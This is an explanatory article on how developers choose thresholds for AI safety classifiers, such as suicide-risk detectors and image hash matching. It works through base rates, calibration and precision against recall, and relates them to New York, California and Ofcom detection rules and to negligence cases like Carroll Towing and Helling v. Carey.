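# Setting thresholds for AI safety classifiers under laws that require reasonable detection

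## Detection duties, classifier scores and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, conversation or account is to fall in a harmful category, such as threats of violence or expressions of suicidal thoughts. AI developers and online platforms run these classifiers alongside their products and act when a score reaches a chosen threshold. At any threshold, the classifier will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. Several recent laws, including a New York statute on companion chatbots (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), require companies to make reasonable efforts at detection but do not specify how many errors of either kind are acceptable. Each company has to decide that itself, because the software needs a threshold to run.

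### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the conditions of compliance in advance, as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour does. A standard calls for judgment about the circumstances. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) give the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. The store owes reasonable care rather than a cleanup within a fixed number of minutes, and a court decides afterwards whether it took too long. The court could look at how long most stores take, but Patel and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on how long a store should take. They build on a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that lay people place the reasonable amount of something (weeks of delay on a building project, say) between the amount they think average and the amount they think ideal. If this applies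 to classifiers, a developer cannot assume that matching the industry's usual rate of missed cases is enough.

A legislature might leave the number out partly because of cost and partly because it doesn't know enough to set one. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply because people must predict what an adjudicator will decide. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators of the most capable AI systems begin mostly with broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are still young, and a detailed rule can quickly go out of date. They would move towards rules as knowledge improves. They acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty, cost more to enforce, and leave interpretation to companies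 whose incentives differ from the public's, so they also recommend close oversight.

Some technology laws set numerical thresholds, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares several. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, has two: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The European Union's DORA, which covers financial firms, has finer thresholds, such as whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or lasts over 24 hours. All these figures measure the size of an incident, and none is a permitted error rate.

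### What the score means

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its suicide and self-harm classifier in December 2025 as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. Many classifiers of this sort are themselves language models, which researchers call guard models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how such a model produces a score. The guard model reads the text together with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". For each possible next word it computes a raw number, z, and the software rescales the numbers for the two labels:

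p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but it is reliable as one only if the model is well calibrated. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases it labels with confidence p, a share p of the labels is correct. For example, nine in ten of the labels it gives at 90% confidence should be right. Researchers measure how far a model departs from this ideal with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. A bin with an average confidence of 95% in which only 80% of the labels are right has a gap of 15 percentage points.

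Guard models have done badly by this measure. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for judging users' prompts and 11.4% for judging chatbots' replies, and anything above 10% typically counts as poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts at 90 to 100% confidence. Newer designs do better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues report an error of 8.75% for their own model, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a widely used competitor. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rescaling all of a guard model's scores by one fitted constant cut its error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

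A poorly calibrated classifier can still be useful. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard was on average the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, and a developer can set a threshold on a good ranking by measuring the errors at each score directly. But the developer cannot read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm, or assume that a threshold will work the same way when the traffic changes. *UniGuard* (2026) addresses the second problem by training for confidence scores that stay stable across different kinds of input.

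### One service, one million conversations

Take a companion chatbot with 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 2,000 express suicidal thoughts. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is 0.2%. (Doctors call it prevalence.) Suppose that at the developer's chosen threshold the classifier flags 80% of the 2,000 conversations and 1% of the other 998,000. Call this setting A. A week then looks like this:

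| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expresses suicidal thoughts | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Does not | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

The 400 missed conversations are false negatives, and the 9,980 false alarms are false positives. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 1,600 out of 11,580, or about 14%, so roughly six in seven flagged conversations involve someone who expressed no suicidal thoughts.

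A false-positive rate of 1% sounds small, and the low precision surprises most people who meet it for the first time. The cause is the base rate. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so a small fraction of them still swamps the detections. In symbols, with base rate b:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. At setting A, the classifier judges 989,620 conversations correctly, an accuracy of about 99.0%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.8% and miss all 2,000 conversations it should have flagged.

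Test results can mislead in a similar way. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed to include precision, recall and both error rates among its measures when testing tools that detect terrorist and child-abuse material. It acknowledges in its consultation annexes that such material is rare on most services, and that a test set may still contain more of it than real traffic does, in order to test the tools properly. With the same model and threshold, the classifier in setting A would show a precision of nearly 99% on a test set that is half harmful. A law that set a minimum precision would therefore also have to specify the mix of cases. Ofcom would also like its test data to include extra "near-neighbours", harmless items that closely resemble the illegal ones. These tend to make the measured false-positive rate higher than it would be on everyday traffic.

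The 0.2% in the example is invented but realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Whether the base rate counts users or messages makes a large difference to precision. With setting A's error rates and a base rate of 0.05%, precision would drop to about 4%.

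The base rate also undermines the most common default threshold, 0.5. Lek and colleagues use it as the standard for comparing guard models, noting that the true ratio of unsafe to safe cases is often unknown in practice. Their own model's score is a probability that assumes half of all cases are unsafe. In the example service, the odds of harm before reading any text are 1 to 499. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 on a balanced set, becomes odds of 9 to 499, or a probability of about 1.8%. Assuming the score is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set, it would have to exceed 0.998 for suicidal thoughts to be more likely than not.

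All these counts depend on what belongs in the category. Anthropic's published protocol covers users who seek guidance on helping someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Flagging a novelist's chapter on these themes is correct under that definition but a false alarm in the example, which counts only people expressing such thoughts themselves. Even among those people, it can be unclear who belongs in the category. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe a spectrum from passive wishes to be dead through planning and intent to an attempt. A person can move in both directions along it within a single conversation.

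### Moving the threshold

Setting A is one of many possible choices. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more of the 2,000 but also flags more of the 998,000. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and setting A is the point 1% along and 80% up. A threshold and its error rates are together called an operating point. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, while raising the curve itself takes a better model. The curve does not show the base rate, so a classifier with an impressive curve can still have a precision of 14%. The choice of operating point depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which a later section works through.

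Some classifiers offer few thresholds to choose from. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same as in setting A, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. A developer who buys a classifier on its headline accuracy may find that no threshold gives the error rates the lawyers want.

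### What a flag sets off

A flag has no effect until the company attaches a response to it, and responses differ greatly in how much they harm a person flagged by mistake. The mildest is a notice. On Claude.ai, a flag brings up a banner that points to helplines, and someone shown it by mistake loses only a moment's attention. Anthropic's help pages also describe a short digital safety plan that users can make for themselves.

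Other responses change the conversation itself. Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models that apply safety guidelines more consistently. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, the chatbot Pi acknowledges the user's distress, refers the user to local crisis services, and interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide. Interrupting a conversation is more disruptive than showing a banner. When the fast guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* checked chatbot answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95% of harmful answers before they finished, along with 28.5% of harmless ones. Saltz and Leibowicz add that breaking off a conversation with a person in crisis may itself do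 harm, even when the flag is correct.

A company can also send flagged cases to human reviewers. Review filters out false alarms, but it takes labour and exposes private conversations to strangers. If each of setting A's 11,580 weekly flags took five minutes, review would take 965 hours a week, or about 24 full-time jobs. Some systems save labour by referring only the cases about which the classifier is unsure. This works only if the classifier's confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right. *UniGuard* reports that the version of its model without calibration training scored well on the cases it decided alone but would have passed most cases on to a reviewer.

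Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults. When a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. The review matters because an adult whose account is closed by mistake loses access to the whole service.

The most drastic response is to call the police. OpenAI's policy of August 2025, which Saltz and Leibowicz quote, allowed referral to law enforcement when human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but excluded self-harm cases to respect users' privacy. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police. A company that did so using setting A, without human review, would report 9,980 conversations a week in which nobody had expressed a suicidal thought. Reporting might not make the correctly identified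 people safer either. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and they note that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalization. Users who expect a chatbot to report them may also hide these thoughts, and the classifier could not then detect them.

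## The wording of detection laws and regulators' codes

### New York's "reasonable efforts"

Section 1701 of New York's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), forbids a company to operate an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts and expressions of self-harm. The protocol must include detecting such expressions and, "upon detection", giving the user a notice that refers them to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

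Under this sentence, a company with no detection at all breaks the law whatever its reasons, and a company that detects suicidal thoughts must show the notice. The duty covers only thoughts that a user expresses to the companion, so a company need not predict who will attempt suicide from other evidence, such as the hours at which people log in. How thoroughly the company must search depends on the word "reasonable". In the previous section's example, the 1,600 people whom the classifier correctly flags each week must receive a referral, but the statute gives no way to tell whether 400 missed people are too many.

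The phrase "upon detection" creates a difficulty for a company that uses several thresholds. Suppose it sends conversations that score above 0.6 to human reviewers but shows the crisis notice only above 0.9. A conversation that scores 0.7 reaches a reviewer, but the user doesn't see the notice. The state could argue that the company detected the user's distress and then failed to do what the statute requires. The simplest way to avoid that argument is to show the notice at the lowest threshold in the system, since a mistaken notice does little harm.

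AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full article in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The article defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service bots. Self-harm means intentional self-injury, with or without an intent to die. The article does not define suicidal ideation, so a company must decide whether a passing wish not to wake up qualifies before it can count the cases its classifier misses.

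The legislature did use numbers where compliance is easy to measure. A companion must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human.

The attorney general enforces the article and can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. At that maximum, a deficient protocol would cost about $5.5 million a year. Because the penalty is set per day, the maximum appears to be the same for a classifier that misses 40 people a week as for one that misses 400. The article gives users no right to sue, although a bereaved family might rely on the statute in an ordinary negligence suit, under the doctrine of negligence per se.

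The statute does not penalize false alarms. A company concerned only with avoiding penalties would therefore set a very low threshold and show the crisis notice to a large share of its users. The word "reasonable" is the only part of the sentence that lets a company argue that too many unneeded notices would annoy users or lead them to ignore the notice.

Australia's minimum-age law for social media, in effect since 10 December 2025, uses a similar phrase for a different detection problem. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but does not define the phrase. A false alarm there can lock an adult out of an account until they prove their age, which is a more serious error than an unneeded banner, and any judgment of what is reasonable has to take that into account.

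### "Evidence-based methods" and clinical best practice

Other states have tried to say more about how a company should detect suicidal thoughts. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with recent laws that require companion chatbots to detect such thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Several of these laws call for "evidence-based methods". California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, for example, requires operators to use them to measure suicidal ideation.

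The phrase restricts which tool a developer can use but not the threshold it runs at. A developer could pick a classifier backed by several published validation studies and still run it at a threshold that misses half of all cases, because the method would have evidence behind it at any threshold. To rule out a careless threshold, a regulator would have to read "method" as including the threshold and ask for evidence for that too.

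Hanson doubts that operators can satisfy even the narrower reading. He reports that there is no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. One candidate is ecological momentary assessment, in which researchers send people short surveys several times a day. It depends on people answering honestly and often. Researchers also disagree about which signals best predict self-harm. Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models recognised explicit statements of intent but were inconsistent with passive ones. When a user mentioned wondering about death lately, one chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. If "suicidal ideation" in these laws includes passive thoughts, missed cases will tend to be concentrated among them.

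Connecticut's SB 5 will require operators to apply "clinical best practices and expertise" when they respond to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. As Hanson reports it, the wording concerns the response, so it affects what should happen after a flag more than when the classifier should flag. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to self-harm "intent", which a company often has to infer from context because the user has not stated it. This requires a wider search than New York's law does and makes the boundary of the category harder to draw.

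In the Future of Privacy Forum article, Hanson notes that the state laws require a referral and that none of them sets a threshold for ending a conversation. The laws also leave unclear when a user counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. Hanson envisions operators writing their own protocols and hoping that regulators will find them sufficient.

The cost of a miss depends partly on who can enforce the law. State attorneys general generally enforce these laws, but Hanson lists California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington among the states that also let private people sue. Under SB 243, an injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company's potential liability in California therefore grows with the number of users injured as a result of its misses, which ties it more directly to recall than New York's daily penalty does.

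Most of the laws also require operators to publish aggregate figures on crisis referrals or report them to a state agency. At setting A, the example service would report 11,580 referrals a week, a total that combines 1,600 correct flags with 9,980 false alarms and leaves out the 400 people the classifier missed. If the developer lowered the threshold, the total would rise, but an agency could not tell from it whether the company had found more people in danger or only flagged more harmless conversations. Hanson makes the related point that operators will struggle to report accurately because language models miss passive ideation, and that a surplus of false reports could overwhelm the reporting systems.

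To do better, a company would have to estimate how many cases its classifier misses, which requires keeping and labelling some conversations that the classifier did not flag. But Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy law heavily restrict the processing of inferred health data, which include an algorithm's conclusion about someone's state of mind. Where users can revoke their consent, those who use a chatbot for mental-health support may drop out of the data, although they are the people most relevant to the estimate.

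### Britain's code on matching intimate images

American laws of this kind concentrate on users who go undetected, while the code from Ofcom, the British regulator, covers both false negatives and false positives. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, online services must use proportionate measures to keep users from encountering certain serious kinds of illegal content, and Ofcom issues codes of practice that describe how. The government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* calls the contents of these codes recommended measures that providers can take to comply. A service may comply in another way, but it would have to show that its measures are good enough.

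Ofcom's *Statement: Detecting intimate image abuse* (May 2026) announced a new measure recommending hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from a file, and a service compares the hashes of uploaded images with a database of hashes from known abuse images. Cryptographic hash matching finds only identical files, while perceptual hash matching also finds near copies, such as resized pictures. With perceptual matching, the operator chooses how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. This cut-off works like a classifier's threshold, because a looser one catches more altered copies of abuse images but also more innocent pictures that resemble them.

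The wording is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June. Either House could have rejected the draft within 40 days. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the measure came into force on 30 September 2026. The measure applies to services where users can share images and the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if they are pornography or file-sharing services or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It also covers large services where the risk is medium.

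A service that uses perceptual matching should configure it to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In choosing that balance, the service should take into account:

- its risk of intimate image abuse, including any information reasonably available about how common such images are on the service;
- the proportion of detected content that is a false positive;
- how well its systems and processes identify false positives.

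In the previous section's terms, the base rate is how common the images are, and one minus precision is the proportion of detected content that is a false positive. At setting A that proportion would be 86%, although the false-positive rate is only 1%. A developer who reported the 1% to Ofcom under this heading would be giving the wrong figure.

The last factor makes the cut-off depend on what happens after a match. Suppose that human reviewers checked every flag at setting A, upheld all the correct ones and rejected 95% of the false alarms. The service would then act on 1,600 correct flags and 499 wrong ones, so about 76% of its actions would be right. A service with good reviewers can defend a looser cut-off than one that removes images automatically.

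The listed factors do not include the share of harmful images that the system misses. The phrase they explain mentions recall, and a high risk of abuse is a reason to favour recall, but the code does not tell the service to estimate it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) partly fills this gap. It advises that proper quality assurance is likely to require people to review content the system did not detect, which a service can find through user reports, complaints or sampling. Such content counts as a false negative if it proves to be illegal and of the kind the system was configured to catch.

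The code also varies the response according to how much the service knows. Some databases contain unverified hashes, which come from images that nobody had confirmed as depicting abuse when the hashes were added. The first time an image matches an unverified hash, the service should treat the image as suspect and review it. For other matches, a service with enough confidence in its system may take the image down at once. Human moderators should still check an "appropriate proportion" of detected content. Ofcom expects a larger proportion where the service favours recall, unless other technology verifies the matches, and a smaller one where confidence is high and review would delay a takedown. The service should also consider how a mistake affects the person who posted the image, such as through lost access or lost income, and how quickly it can reverse the mistake.

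The procedural duties are much firmer than the balance itself. At least every six months, the service should review the system's performance and whether the balance is still appropriate. It should also keep a written record of how it struck the balance, what information it considered, and what it did after each review. An inspector can easily tell whether a review took place in the last six months. Ofcom classes these duties, along with the balance, as safeguards for users' freedom of expression and privacy. The record is therefore meant to show how the service protected those rights as well as how it tried to catch abuse.

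Ofcom has begun to enforce the new measure, but so far on more basic matters than the choice of cut-off. It opened an enforcement programme on 9 September 2026 and had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October. Several were installing the matching system of StopNCII.org, the leading outside database, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom also announced investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult services. It said it is investigating whether they use proportionate measures to prevent and remove illegal content, and it mentioned no dispute about an error rate.

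### The minimum standards of accuracy

The British government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse) on 4 September 2026. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which orders a particular service to use accredited technology to find such content. Technology must meet the standards to be accredited. Ofcom's power covers public content for both categories, but private messages only for child abuse.

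Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft that Ofcom published with its advice in May, subject to the Secretary of State's approval. The draft sets no maximum false-positive rate and no minimum recall. It sets pass marks for evidence. A developer who wants accreditation answers questions under 16 objectives, which fall under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing, falls short of the 1-point level or appears misleading. The score for an objective is:

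score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

The technology must score at least 80 on the Performance Metrics objective and at least 40 on every other objective. It must also score at least 60 on each principle, a score the assessor calculates by pooling all the questions under that principle.

A worked score shows how strict the 80 is. Ofcom also published illustrative questions, five of them on performance metrics. They may change before the scheme opens. Take an invented developer with strong evidence on everything except long-term performance:

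| Question about | Evidence submitted | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Overall performance, including the false-positive rate | Independently verified results on large, varied datasets | 5 |
| Edge cases where errors are more common | Detailed error analysis and proven remedies | 5 |
| Performance over time | One study lasting four months | 1 |
| Effect of different kinds of input | Tests across a wide range of image quality | 5 |
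| Confidence scores | Reliable scores for all relevant content types | 5 |
| Total | | 21 of 25 |

The technology passes with a score of 84. If the evidence on confidence scores covered only a few types of content, that answer would earn 1 point, the total would drop to 17, and the technology would fail with a score of 68. With five questions, a developer can have only one answer below full marks and still pass.

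That one answer can score 0, since full marks on the other four total exactly 80. The question on confidence scores is the one where Ofcom expects documents on how a developer sets thresholds and trades precision against recall. Under the illustrative questions, a developer could therefore submit nothing on that subject and still pass the objective.

The draft also sets a pass mark of 60 for the overall score, a weighted average of the scores on the four principles (30%, 30%, 30% and 10%). This overall mark is redundant, because a technology that passes every principle has scored at least 60 on each, so its weighted average must also be at least 60.

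The false-positive rate is the one metric that every developer must report. This is sensible for a test done before anyone knows where the technology will run, because the rate, unlike precision, does not depend directly on how common illegal content is. But the reporting requirement does not set a maximum rate. A technology that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items and one that wrongly flags 5% could earn the same points if their developers documented them equally well and showed that each suited its intended setting. Among 998,000 harmless items, the first would produce 998 false alarms and the second 49,900.

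Ofcom had considered a tougher test. Its *Technology notices consultation* of December 2024 proposed either the audit of evidence alone or the audit followed by independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run all technologies of the same type on the same dataset. Ofcom dropped the testing stage partly because of the cost to itself and to developers, and partly because the extra expense and complexity might deter developers from applying. Accreditation is voluntary, so if few developers apply, Ofcom will have few technologies that it can order a service to use.

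Britain's National Crime Agency had asked for test datasets with an explicit ratio of illegal to harmless material, but Ofcom declined to set a ratio. It added that even if it prescribed a dataset for developers' own tests, it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had run the tests honestly. That objection is fair, but independent testing would have met it. Without a common test, one developer's 0.5% false-positive rate may come from harder material than another's 0.1%, so nobody can reliably compare the two.

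Ofcom will not decide how many errors are acceptable until it considers a notice for a particular service. It would then look at the technology's false-positive rate and consider whether to have an independent party test it for compatibility with that service. The social media company X had asked for evaluation on X itself, but Ofcom replied that at accreditation it does not yet know which service might have to use the technology. According to Ofcom's plan for implementing the Act, once the standards are published, Ofcom or a third party must still set up the accreditation process before Ofcom can issue the first notice.

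### Whether an "appropriate balance" is precise enough to be law

Graham Smith, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, argues that criteria of this kind may be too vague to count as law. His article *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), published by SCL, a British technology-law society, responds to a wider set of Ofcom proposals from June 2025. These would require certain large platforms to assess automated tools for detecting fraud, grooming and encouragement of suicide, among other things, and to use them if suitable. They would also require the same "appropriate balance between precision and recall", and they listed nearly the same factors as the later measure on intimate images. For child abuse images and grooming, they also listed the importance of sending few false positives to the National Crime Agency.

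The argument starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. A law that makes platforms block or remove posts interferes with freedom of expression, so the interference must be "prescribed by law". A court decides whether it is before considering whether it is proportionate. Smith takes the standard for "prescribed by law" from two UK Supreme Court judgments by Lord Sumption. A law can rely on general principles if people can apply them predictably, with expert advice where necessary, but not if its reach depends in practice on the will of whoever applies it.

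Smith thinks Ofcom's criteria fail the "prescribed by law" test. They let the platform decide how accurate the tool must be, how many false positives are acceptable and how much of the output people should review. Two similar platforms could consider every listed factor and reach opposite conclusions, and a user could not foresee which posts either would remove. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. A court would also have trouble judging proportionality, since it would have no stated error rate to assess. A fixed limit on the error rate would pass the "prescribed by law" test even if it were a bad limit, and a court could then strike it down as disproportionate.

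In passages that Smith quotes, Ofcom defends flexibility on the grounds that the right balance between precision and recall depends on the type of harm, the level of risk and the service. One platform may favour recall and use human reviewers to remove the false alarms, while another may favour precision because a mistake would seriously affect users' rights. Ofcom also stresses that detected content would first go through the platform's moderation process, and that the proposal does not itself recommend removing it. It defends the accuracy standards by arguing that terrorist content often requires judgments about context that child abuse material does not, that broad principles can cover both, and that evidence requirements should be able to change as technology develops.

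Base rates support Ofcom's position to some extent. Suppose a code required at least half of all flagged items to be illegal. A system with setting A's recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 14% on a service where 0.2% of items are illegal, and about 62% on one where 2% are. It would breach the code on the first service and comply on the second, although it would be equally likely to flag a harmless post on both. But this shows only that precision is a poor choice for a universal limit. Ofcom could cap the false-positive rate for each type of response, with a stricter cap for automatic removal than for human review, and still let services choose their tools. Smith's objection is stronger against the absence of any figure than against flexibility itself.

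The six-month reviews and written records address part of the objection, because they give Ofcom, and perhaps later a court, something to examine when deciding whether a service's balance was proportionate. They do little to help users predict whether a post will stay up, because the code does not require services to publish the records. Intimate-image matching is also an easier case than most, because it looks for copies of particular images in a database, and someone who posts an unrelated holiday photograph runs a fairly small risk of a false match. A classifier for encouragement of suicide has to interpret new text, often without the context that would settle its meaning, so its results are much harder for users to predict.

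Smith accepts that Ofcom is in a difficult position, because it must avoid dictating technology while keeping the effects of its codes foreseeable. The Act also requires the measures in a code to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they entail in practice. A provider can easily understand that it must review its settings twice a year and write down its reasons, but it is much less clear that it can work out from the same text how many innocent images it may flag.

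## Court decisions on reasonable care

No court appears to have ruled on whether a particular classifier threshold was reasonable. If a bereaved family sues a chatbot company whose classifier missed a suicidal user, the court will have to rely on older negligence cases about barges, eye tests and therapists, and on more recent disputes about data security.

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking too little care, the breach caused an injury, and the injury produced actual damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) reports that defendants seldom contest duty, because modern courts define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Careless conduct that injures nobody is not negligence in law. If a company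 failed to detect 400 suicidal users a week and all of them stayed safe, it could still owe New York a daily penalty, but none of those users could sue it for negligence. The choice of threshold mainly affects whether the defendant breached its duty.

### The Hand formula and the untaken precaution

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody noticed the leak, because the bargee (the barge's attendant) had left 21 hours before the accident. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner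 was partly to blame for the bargee's absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if

B < P × L

For example, if a $500 precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss, P × L is $1,000, so a reasonable owner takes the precaution.

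Hand put no numbers into his formula. He pointed to the short January days and heavy wartime traffic, and held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that many courts follow, lists much the same factors without a formula: the likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of reducing the risk.

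The narrow holding is typical. The plaintiff names a precaution that the defendant failed to take, and the court decides whether reasonable care required it, usually without ruling on how careful the defendant was in general. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Harris v. Groth* (1983), a patient wanted the jury to consider whether her doctor should have performed unspecified "additional diagnostic tests". The court upheld the trial judge's refusal, partly because her case rested on only one test and the wording could have led the jury to speculate about others.

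With a classifier, the untaken precaution will usually be a lower threshold or an added review step. Suppose the service in the first section's example could lower its threshold, which would raise its recall from 80% to 90% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. Each week it would catch 200 more people in danger and wrongly flag 19,960 more conversations. A family's lawyer would argue that reaching those people justifies showing 19,960 more crisis notices by mistake. If each flag led to a call to the police, the same threshold would be much harder to defend.

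The plaintiff must also show that the precaution would have prevented the injury. Hand separated the collision damage to the *Anna C* from the damage caused by its sinking, because a bargee could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose but could have called for the pumps. The owner bore a third of the sinking damage and none of the collision damage. Classifier scores allow a similar separation. If the company ran its classifier at 0.9 and the family argues for 0.6, a conversation that scored 0.3 would have gone unflagged at either threshold. A conversation that scored 0.7 would have been flagged only at 0.6, and the family would still have to show that the notice or review would probably have made a difference.

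### When a whole industry lags

A company might defend its threshold by showing that its competitors use similar ones. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits that defence. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had heard a forecast and taken shelter. Suitable receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, yet only one towing line supplied them to its tugs. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must make the final decision.

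That passage went further than the case required. Hand noted that there was no settled custom, because some operators had receivers and some did not, and he sided with those who did. A plaintiff suing an AI company might find it easier to show that some competitors take a precaution than to prove that a whole industry is careless. If one chatbot company sends borderline conversations to human reviewers and publishes good results, its competitors will have to explain why they do not. But Choi expects courts to hold developers to techniques in common use, not to cutting-edge research that few have put into practice.

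### *Helling v. Carey*

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a screening decision. The plaintiff, Barbara Helling, had seen the same eye doctors since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She had probably had it for ten years. She had already lost almost all her peripheral vision, and her central vision had narrowed to about 5 by 10 degrees.

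Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Dr. Carey testified that 2 or 3% of people over 40 had glaucoma, compared with about one in 25,000 of those under 40. On those figures, the base rate was at least 500 times lower in the younger group. The law at the time led the jury to find for the doctors. Courts doubted that lay people could judge medical practice, so they let doctors, unlike most businesses, rely on custom as a complete defence.

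The Washington Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It said that the test was simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, involved no judgment, and would undoubtedly detect the disease. It also said that the one patient in 25,000 was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. Quoting *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury had to decide only the amount of damages.

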